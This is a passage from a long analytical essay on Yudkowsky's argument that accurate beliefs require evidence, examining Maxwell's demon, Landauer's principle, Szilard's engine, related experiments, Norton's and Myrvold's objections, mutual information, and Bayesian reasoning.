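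Now let the left side be four times as large as the right. To erase, the operator slides the partition to the middle. This takes 0.47kT of work if the molecule is on the left. If it is on the right, the molecule pushes the partition and does 0.92kT of work. On average the operator gains 0.22kT. The operator then removes the partition and compresses the molecule into the left four-fifths of the box, which takes 0.22kT, so erasing requires no net work on average. But recording outcome 1 now takes kT ln 4, because the molecule must move from the larger side to the smaller one. Since that happens half the time, measurement takes kT ln 2 on average.

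| Volumes, left to right | Measurement | Erasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0 | 0.69 kT | 0.69 kT |
| 4:1 | 0.69 kT | 0 | 0.69 kT |
| 16:1 | 1.39 kT | −0.69 kT | 0.69 kT |

In the last row, erasing the memory actually delivers work, and measurement costs twice as much.

A less reliable measurement can take less work. For a yes-or-no measurement that is wrong one time in ten, a formula in Sagawa and Ueda's review *Information Thermodynamics* (2012) gives mutual information of 0.37 in natural units. Measuring and erasing together then take at least 0.37kT of work, which is also the most the demon can extract using the result, so it can make no net gain.

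This confirms Yudkowsky's claim about the total work, and his reductio depends only on the total because it concerns a complete cycle. But the difference isn't merely verbal, because how the work divides between the two steps is a physical fact that someone could measure for any particular memory. A mind with plenty of blank memory of the equal-halves kind could keep learning for some time without doing any work.

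Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert found a related limit for learning in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2017). They studied a simple neural network that learns to classify inputs from labelled examples while heat makes its connection strengths fluctuate randomly. The mutual information between the correct labels and the network's answers can't exceed the entropy gained by the connections plus the entropy the network gives off as heat. Copying onto a blank memory meets the same limit exactly, because the memory gains 2 bits of entropy, gives off no heat, and acquires 2 bits of mutual information.

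### Experiments

Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues, including Sagawa and Ueda, turned information into energy in 2010. They used a plastic bead about 0.3 micrometres across, free to rotate in liquid, and applied electric fields that acted on it like a spiral staircase. Jolts from surrounding molecules usually moved the bead down the stairs but sometimes moved it up. A camera tracked the bead, and when it had moved up, a computer shifted the field to stop it from falling back. The bead climbed, gaining about 28 per cent of the maximum energy that the information could have provided. The experiment confirms the upper limit on how much work information can provide, but it doesn't test the minimum energy that observation requires, because the camera and computer used vastly more energy than the bead gained.

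In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat given off by erasing a one-bit memory. The memory was a glass bead 2 micrometres wide, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the traps from over 8kT to about 2kT, pushed the bead towards one side by moving the liquid around it, and raised the barrier again. Fast erasure gave off more heat than Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2. As they slowed the process, to as long as 40 seconds, the average heat fell and levelled off near that minimum.

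In *Entropic Costs of Extracting Classical Ticks from a Quantum Clock*, Vivek Wadhia and colleagues (2025) built a clock in which each tick was a single electron hopping through a pair of tiny semiconductor islands, and a nearby sensor detected the hops. Reading the clock took up to a billion times as much energy as running it. This suggests that ordinary instruments use far more energy than the minimum needed for measurement, though the experiment doesn't establish what that minimum is.

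### Norton's objections

Norton thinks the whole literature on information and the demon is a distraction. A demon is supposed to take a closed system, itself included, from a large region of phase space to a smaller one. Liouville's theorem forbids this, so no demon can work. In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026), he points out that the same argument applies to devices such as Smoluchowski's trapdoor, which don't gather or erase information in any obvious sense.

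Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, since he starts from the same theorem. Norton objects to people who defend the second law by arguing that handling information increases entropy, when they derived that claim by assuming the law. Bennett concedes much of the point. He calls Landauer's principle, in a sense, a restatement of the second law, but defends it as useful for teaching and explanation. Yudkowsky instead assumes the second law and infers a limit on knowledge from it, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply to his argument.

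Norton's other main objection is about thermal fluctuations. At the scale of molecules, every part of a device jitters, and a step that has just finished may undo itself. Boltzmann's relation between entropy and probability gives the price of preventing this:

ΔS = k ln (P_fin / P_init)

P_fin is the probability that the system is in the intended final state, and P_init is the probability that a fluctuation has carried it back to the start. Even modest odds of 20 to 1 require creating about 3k of entropy at each step, over four times the 0.69k that Landauer's principle gives for erasing a bit. Szilard's engine has at least five steps: inserting the partition, attaching the weight, letting the gas expand, detaching the weight and putting the partition back. At these odds, the five steps would create about 15k of entropy, while the engine is meant to reduce entropy by only 0.69k. Norton concludes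 that measurement without dissipation, as Bennett proposed, is impossible because a device delicate enough to do it would fluctuate too much to measure anything.

Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan disagreed with Norton in a letter to *Inference* (2019). They describe a particle in a row of N traps. An operator lowers the barriers, pushes the particle slowly to one end with an electric field, and restores the barriers. The slow push takes kT ln N of work, exactly Landauer's minimum. They argue that the process doesn't have to rely on lucky fluctuations because outside work drives it. Norton replied that electric fields and the circuits that control them fluctuate too.

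Wayne Myrvold's reply is more careful about averages. In *Shakin' All Over* (2020), he proves a version of Landauer's principle without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that any process is reversible. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the entropy created when a single procedure resets a memory from each of its two states. Then

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1

If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, each must be at least 0.69k. A procedure can favour one state, but if δ₁ is only 0.1k, δ₂ must be at least 2.35k. Myrvold also argues that slow processes can come as close to reversible as one likes, despite fluctuations.

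Norton and Myrvold disagreed less than it seemed. In a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), they agree that their results are compatible. Norton counts the machinery that moves the pistons and changes the fields, and Myrvold leaves it out. The figure of kT ln 2 from Bérut's experiment likewise leaves out the laser.

Norton also objects that the Shannon entropy of a memory isn't thermodynamic entropy. The probabilities for a free molecule describe its movement between the halves of its box, but in a memory the molecule stays in one half, and the probabilities describe only someone's ignorance of which half it is in. If somebody is 90 per cent sure that a memory with equal halves holds a 0, its Shannon entropy is 0.325 in natural units. By the general form of Landauer's principle, erasing it should then take as little as 0.325kT of energy. Norton says that nobody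 has offered a procedure that uses less than 0.693kT, because every proposed procedure begins by letting the molecule move through the whole box.

Sagawa and Ueda's sliding partition seems to supply one. The operator first slides the partition until the left side has 90 per cent of the volume, which yields 0.368kT of work on average. Removing the partition and compressing the molecule into the left half then takes 0.693kT, so the net work required is 0.325kT. Norton would probably not accept this, and the dispute is again about what drives the process. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he argues that sliding a partition takes different machinery depending on whether the gas is pushing it or resisting it, so it doesn't count as one procedure for both cases.

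The same paper does derive a minimum entropy increase for what Norton calls strong erasure, which leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the memory held. The final state needs at least as much phase-space volume as all the possible starting states combined, so for two states of equal volume, entropy rises by at least k ln 2. Weak erasure, which may leave a trace in the surroundings, has no such minimum. For instance, turning a cylinder on its side erases the record of whether the molecule was on the left or right by converting it into a record of up or down.

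For condition (b), most of this makes the demon's position worse. If Norton is right, observing creates more entropy than Yudkowsky supposed. But this weakens the simple rule of a fixed amount of entropy per bit, because the entropy created by suppressing fluctuations depends on the number of steps, not on how much anyone learns. The per-bit entropy can still be the larger part for a large memory. Strongly erasing 1,000 bits at once creates at least 693k of entropy by Norton's own count of volumes, compared with 3k for making one step reliable.

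### Kastner's quantum argument

Kastner sides with Brillouin, for a different reason. In *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025), she argues that the molecule in Szilard's engine is a quantum system whose wave function fills the box, so it isn't on either side until the partition goes in. Inserting the partition is therefore the measurement. This halves the spread of the molecule's position. By the uncertainty principle, she argues, the spread of its momentum doubles, so the variance of its momentum quadruples. She identifies thermodynamic entropy with the entropy of the momentum distribution, which therefore rises by (k/2) ln 4, or k ln 2. On her account, this increase offsets the demon's entire gain before the demon finds out where the molecule is.

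If this were right, condition (b) would hold at the moment of observation, even for a demon with a blank memory. But the calculation starts from the smallest momentum spread that the uncertainty principle allows, and a molecule at room temperature has a far larger spread. For a nitrogen molecule in a box one micrometre long, the spread due to heat is over 200,000 times that minimum. Doubling the minimum would barely change the total, so the uncertainty principle doesn't require the entropy to rise by k ln 2. Her definition of entropy also leaves out position, which is unusual. Her defence is that the original definition mentions only heat and temperature.

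She has a better case when she discusses an experiment by Mark Raizen, in which a laser beam sorts atoms. Other physicists had presented the experiment as support for the erasure account. Yet by their own description, the beam's entropy rises when an atom scatters a photon in an unpredictable direction, and this scattering is how the beam detects the atom. This isn't surprising after Sagawa and Ueda's result, since some devices will produce entropy when they measure.

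### Twenty watts

These amounts of energy are tiny compared with what a human brain uses, which is roughly 20 watts. At the minimum of kT ln 2 per bit, that would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Norton's 3k per step would still allow more than 10^21 steps a second. Learning a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, takes at least about 2.4 × 10^-11 joules, which a brain uses in roughly a trillionth of a second. A person could waste nearly all of the brain's energy and still have enough to form any belief, so the thermodynamic minimum hardly limits what real thinkers can learn.

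## Does the physics show that beliefs need evidence?

Five months before he brought in thermodynamics, Yudkowsky had already argued that beliefs need evidence. In *What Is Evidence?*, an essay from September 2007, he defines evidence as an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect", with whatever one wants to know about. His example is an untied shoelace. Light bounces off it into the eye, the retina signals to the brain, and the brain ends up in a state it would not have reached if the lace had been tied. Besides being causally linked to the facts, the event has to happen differently depending on what they are, which in technical terms means that it shares mutual information with them. A machine that beeps for the winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps for losing ones.

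On this account, blind faith fails because a belief that would be the same whatever the facts were cannot track them. This explanation doesn't involve heat or work, which raises the question of what the physics adds.

### Faith and sight in Szilard's engine

Szilard's engine puts a price on the failure. Suppose a demon inserts the partition in the middle, then slides it until the side where it believes the molecule to be has 90 per cent of the volume. If the belief is right, the molecule expands from half the cylinder into nine-tenths of it and does kT ln (0.9/0.5), or 0.59kT, of work. If the belief is wrong, the demon has to squeeze the molecule from half the cylinder into a tenth, which takes 1.61kT. A demon that is right in a fraction a of its cycles gets an average of

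W = kT [a ln 1.8 + (1 − a) ln 0.2]

When the belief is unrelated to the molecule, the demon is right half the time and loses 0.51kT per cycle. When the demon has looked and is right 90 per cent of the time, it gains 0.37kT per cycle, not counting the work of measuring and clearing its memory. This gain equals kT times the mutual information between belief and molecule, which in natural units is ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1.

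If the favoured side gets a fraction q of the volume instead of 90 per cent, the average becomes

W = kT [ln 2 + a ln q + (1 − a) ln (1 − q)]

This is largest when q equals a, where it is kT times the mutual information. The demon can choose any confidence q, however close to 1, but it cannot choose a, which depends only on how its belief correlates with the molecule. The table gives results for four demons that all act with 90 per cent confidence.

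| Demon | How often it is right | Mutual information | Average work per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind faith | 50% | 0 | −0.51 kT |
| Brief glance | 60% | 0.02 | −0.29 kT |
| Good look | 90% | 0.37 | +0.37 kT |
| Good look, opposite belief | 10% | 0.37 | −1.39 kT |

The demon that only glances has some evidence but still loses work, because it is far more confident than its evidence warrants. If it set the partition at 60 per cent, it would gain 0.02kT.

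In this illustration, physics only determines the energy that results from acting on a right or wrong belief. It follows from probability that a belief unrelated to the molecule will be right half the time, just as a bet on a coin would be.

### Lucky guesses

Joseph Knecht objected in the essay's comments that people do form accurate beliefs without observing anything. A lottery player who believes she will win, and does, has an accurate belief before the draw. She has no justification for it, so she doesn't know she will win, and Knecht was willing to accept Yudkowsky's claim about knowledge. Another commenter replied that accuracy is difficult to achieve. Anyone can be well calibrated by spreading belief evenly over all the possibilities, but doing so adds no mutual information with the world. Knecht answered that this didn't address the person who happened to be right.

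A single belief can be true by luck, but Yudkowsky's claim holds for methods of forming beliefs. Shannon's mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, so one lucky match between a belief and the world doesn't create any. The demon with blind faith gains energy in half of its cycles, but to gain energy overall across 100 cycles, it would have to be right at least 74 times, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

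Information can also be measured in a single case. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) defines the entropy of an individual state as, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Two states share information to the extent that one program for both is shorter than two separate programs combined. By this measure, a correct guess at 1,000 random bits shares about 1,000 bits with its target, because a program that prints the string once needs little extra code to print it twice. But the paper shows that systems that don't interact cannot gain shared information, apart from minor fluctuations. The chance of guessing all 1,000 bits is 1 in 2^1000. A lucky true belief is therefore the same kind of exception as a glass of water freezing by itself.

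Yudkowsky's answer in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* to the person who guesses the state of boiling water also applies to the lottery player. Nobody can prove that she won't win, but she still has to expect to lose.

### Things one has never touched

Another commenter asked how anyone can know that the universe was in a particular low-entropy state shortly after the Big Bang. A later reply pointed out that part of the answer is testimony, since astronomers made observations and other people heard about them. *What Is Evidence?* already allows for this. Someone who says over the phone that their shoelaces are untied passes on their own correlation with the laces to the listener.

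Condition (a), that a system must interact with whatever it gains information about, is too strict if taken literally. If a traveller packs one glove of a pair without looking and finds a left glove on unpacking abroad, the traveller gains one bit of information about the glove at home without interacting with it. The information comes from a common cause, the packing. Similarly, an astronomer can forecast an eclipse by observing earlier positions of the Moon, which also determine the later ones. Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that any mutual information between systems in the present comes from a common cause in the past.

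The condition needs to allow for intermediaries. If M learns about Y only by way of Z, then

I(M;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

Together, M and Z have only as much information about Y as Z has alone, because M depends on Y only through Z and so adds nothing once Z is known. The same total equals what M has plus whatever Z adds once M is known, which can't be negative. So M has at most as much information about Y as Z has. For example, suppose a witness reports which of two equally likely things happened and is right 90 per cent of the time. The witness supplies 0.53 bits. If a listener mishears one report in ten, the listener is right 82 per cent of the time and has 0.32 bits.

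This proof uses only probability theory and would hold in a universe with no second law. Physics supports its premise that a brain is a physical thing whose state depends on distant events only through what reaches it. But physics doesn't rule out a correlation that existed from the start. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz believed that minds and bodies never influence each other and agree only because God synchronized them at the start, like two well-made clocks. In such a world, beliefs would be accurate without any interaction between mind and object, though God would still be the common cause of both.

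The commenter on the early universe also worried that the low-entropy region is a minute part of phase space, and that no human being has made enough observations to pick it out. Testimony doesn't answer this worry. If the region is a fraction 2^−n of the whole and every state is equally likely beforehand, picking it out does take n bits of evidence. But people don't start by treating every state as equally likely. A smooth early universe has a short description, so anyone who initially gives simple hypotheses more weight can arrive at it with far less evidence. Liouville's theorem doesn't determine which starting assumptions are reasonable. Yudkowsky's argument limits how far a mind can improve on its starting point without evidence, and two people with different starting assumptions can both stay within that limit and still disagree.

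Some starting points are inborn. A fawn can walk soon after birth, so its brain must reflect something about gravity and firm ground before it has had much chance to learn. Natural selection can produce this accuracy. If one of 1,024 equally common genetic variants suits the surroundings and only that one survives, the population has gained 10 bits of information about its surroundings. The fawn inherits its accuracy from ancestors that interacted with the environment and reproduced, while most of their rivals left no descendants. So an individual can hold an accurate belief without ever having gathered evidence for it. But selection can only instil beliefs that affected survival or reproduction, and these may mislead once conditions change, so a strong inborn conviction about gravity deserves more trust than one about the origin of the universe.

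### The digits of pi

Yudkowsky's exception for logical truths makes sense, he explains, because a reversible computer can work them out at arbitrarily low cost.

A tape that holds the first million binary digits of pi shows what he means. As the Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* notes, a fairly simple algorithm generates the digits, yet for practical purposes they look random. Someone who doesn't recognize them would treat the tape as a million random bits and spend at least a million times kT ln 2 erasing it. Someone who does can clear it almost for free, by a method that Ebtekar and Hutter take from Bennett:

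1. Run a program for pi to produce a second copy of the digits, keeping a record of every step.
2. Use the second copy to cancel the digits on the original tape, which leaves it blank.
3. Run the program backwards, which clears the second copy and the record.

Every step is reversible, and only the short program remains. The blank tape can then supply work, as any blank memory can. By Ebtekar and Hutter's measure, the tape had very little entropy all along, so recognizing pi did not lower it. The person who saw only random digits failed to extract the available work. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that his argument describes logically omniscient minds and that any lesser mind will be less efficient.

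The physicist Wojciech Zurek examined whether a demon could gain by compressing its records before erasing them. His paper *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice* defines physical entropy as the sum of two parts: the remaining statistical uncertainty about a system, and the length of the shortest program that reproduces what the demon already knows about it. A measurement reduces the first part and increases the second. A record of all zeros compresses well, but most records of molecules don't, and on average the demon gains nothing by compressing them.

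The exception is still large. A digit of pi is the same in every possible state of the world, so it has no Shannon entropy and nothing can have mutual information with it. A mathematician who proves a theorem in a sealed room therefore learns something that mutual information, the argument's central quantity, doesn't measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) traces the problem to classical information theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. On that assumption, a deterministic process can't create information, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, improved enormously through such a process. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, so finding those moves takes computation but no further evidence.

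### Information without belief

The fourth demon in the table looks carefully and then believes the opposite of what it sees. It has as much mutual information with the molecule as the demon that believes what it sees, but it loses 1.39kT a cycle. Anyone who knew it did this could read its memory, reverse the answer and get net work from an engine. Mutual information therefore measures what an ideal interpreter could learn from a mind's state, and it is the same whether the mind's beliefs are true or false.

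Some things carry information without having beliefs. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, asks what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. He considers a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and then stores its location. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and knocks electrons about. In principle, those traces could reveal the object's position just as well as the computer's memory does, though nobody would say the case knows it. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information also has to be accessible and useful.

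Yudkowsky used a similar example in 2007, writing that light from a shoelace doesn't change a rock in any detectable way, which is why rocks provide poor evidence about shoelaces. Flint's computer case shows how much this claim depends on the word "detectable". One reader of Flint's post defended the simpler definition by pointing out that many unknown influences also disturb the case. If they scramble the traces thoroughly enough, the case carries no information about the object, just as a message encrypted with a random key carries none for someone without the key. This may well be true of real computer cases, but the defense doesn't apply to the demon that believes the opposite, because its memory is perfectly legible.

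None of this undermines the step Yudkowsky needs, from accurate beliefs to mutual information. If a method yields true beliefs more often than chance, its results share mutual information with the facts, and that information must have a source. The converse doesn't hold, since a mind can contain a great deal of information about something and still be wrong about it.

### Must every mind be partly Bayesian?

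In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky relies on that converse when he infers that a mind that gained 10 bits of mutual information must have updated at least partly as Bayes's rule dictates. The demon that believes the opposite is a counterexample, because it gains information on every cycle without breaking any physical law, yet updates in the wrong direction each time.

Yudkowsky's claim is safer if it starts from true beliefs, as it does elsewhere in the essay. A mind that is right more often than chance must, on average, have shifted towards the truth when the evidence pointed there. But calling such a mind "Bayesian" describes very little about it. Suppose a mind gets two independent readings of a yes-or-no question, each right 90 per cent of the time, and ignores the first and believes the second. It has no prior and calculates no probabilities, yet it gains 0.53 bits of information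 about the answer. Combining both readings by Bayes's rule would give 0.74 bits. Yudkowsky would call the simpler rule an inefficient form of Bayesian inference, but photographic film would count as one on the same grounds.

Yudkowsky warns that calling a process Bayesian explains nothing until one can see in detail how the probabilities flow through it. He expects sceptics to cite useful ad hoc tools such as regularized linear regression, but that example supports his view. A common version of the method penalizes large coefficients, and it gives the same estimates as Bayes's rule with a prior that makes small ones more likely. Bayes's rule sets the standard for how much one can learn from given evidence, but the second law doesn't imply that every successful mind works by approximating it.

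### An analogy or a physical law?

Yudkowsky describes the link between thermodynamics and thought in different ways. In the essay, he calls forming accurate beliefs "a very physical, very real process". In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, published the same day, he refers to "the mathematical analogy between thermodynamics and cognition". The second sequel treats thermodynamics as a special case of probability theory.

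The link between beliefs and thermodynamics is literal for some beliefs but not others. If a belief about where a molecule is correlates with its actual position, an engine can turn that correlation into work. Similarly, someone who knows which way up a coin lies under a cup can turn it to heads without using the minimum energy needed to erase an unknown bit. But a true belief about who won an ancient battle can't drive an engine in this way, because the armies no longer exist. The historian's brain still uses energy, but the historian needs documents because of the inequality for intermediaries, which doesn't involve energy. The general rule that accurate beliefs need evidence therefore rests on probability theory, and Maxwell's demon is a special case of it.

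### Rejecting an argument without finding the flaw

Yudkowsky's closing challenge, to name the step that breaks the laws of physics, assumes we can reject an argument without finding its flaw. This is sometimes reasonable. He once knew a man who said he had designed gears that would produce thrust without pushing against anything, and that he had a spreadsheet to prove it. Classical mechanics conserves momentum, so any spreadsheet based on it that shows such thrust must contain a mistake. The case is clear because the inventor accepts classical mechanics, which rules out his device.

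A commenter objected that failing to name such a step doesn't mean none exists. The commenter wrote that people first thought the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen thought experiment violated causality, and only later learned to separate causality from locality. An inventor may likewise have found something that fits the laws of nature in a way nobody yet understands. The commenter still thought the burden of proof lay with the inventor.

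An impossibility proof deserves more weight the surer one is that it covers the case. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure that it does, and would miss the flaw in a bad argument of this length one time in five. Suppose too that the argument is sound if the proof doesn't cover it. After searching for a flaw and finding none, the reader should still be about 95 per cent sure that there is one. If the reader starts out only 60 per cent sure, the same search should reduce that to 23 per cent.

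The starting figure is very close to 100 per cent for a machine made of gears, and equally high for someone who claims to know the order of a shuffled deck without having seen it or heard about it. Most long arguments about unseen things are different, because they start from premises based on observation and claim that something further follows. Anyone making such an argument can point to the premises as evidence. Whether the conclusion follows is then a question of logic, which Yudkowsky set aside, or of how strongly the evidence supports it, which someone has to check step by step. A critic who had dismissed AlphaZero's training because no new data was coming in would have applied a valid theorem to a case outside its assumptions.

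Yudkowsky has since used the comparison in debates about artificial intelligence. According to *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022), he likened researchers with plans for making advanced AI safe to inventors who answer each criticism of a perpetual motion machine by adding more pulleys. But those plans contradict no known theorem comparable to the conservation of energy, so a critic has to find the faulty step in each plan.
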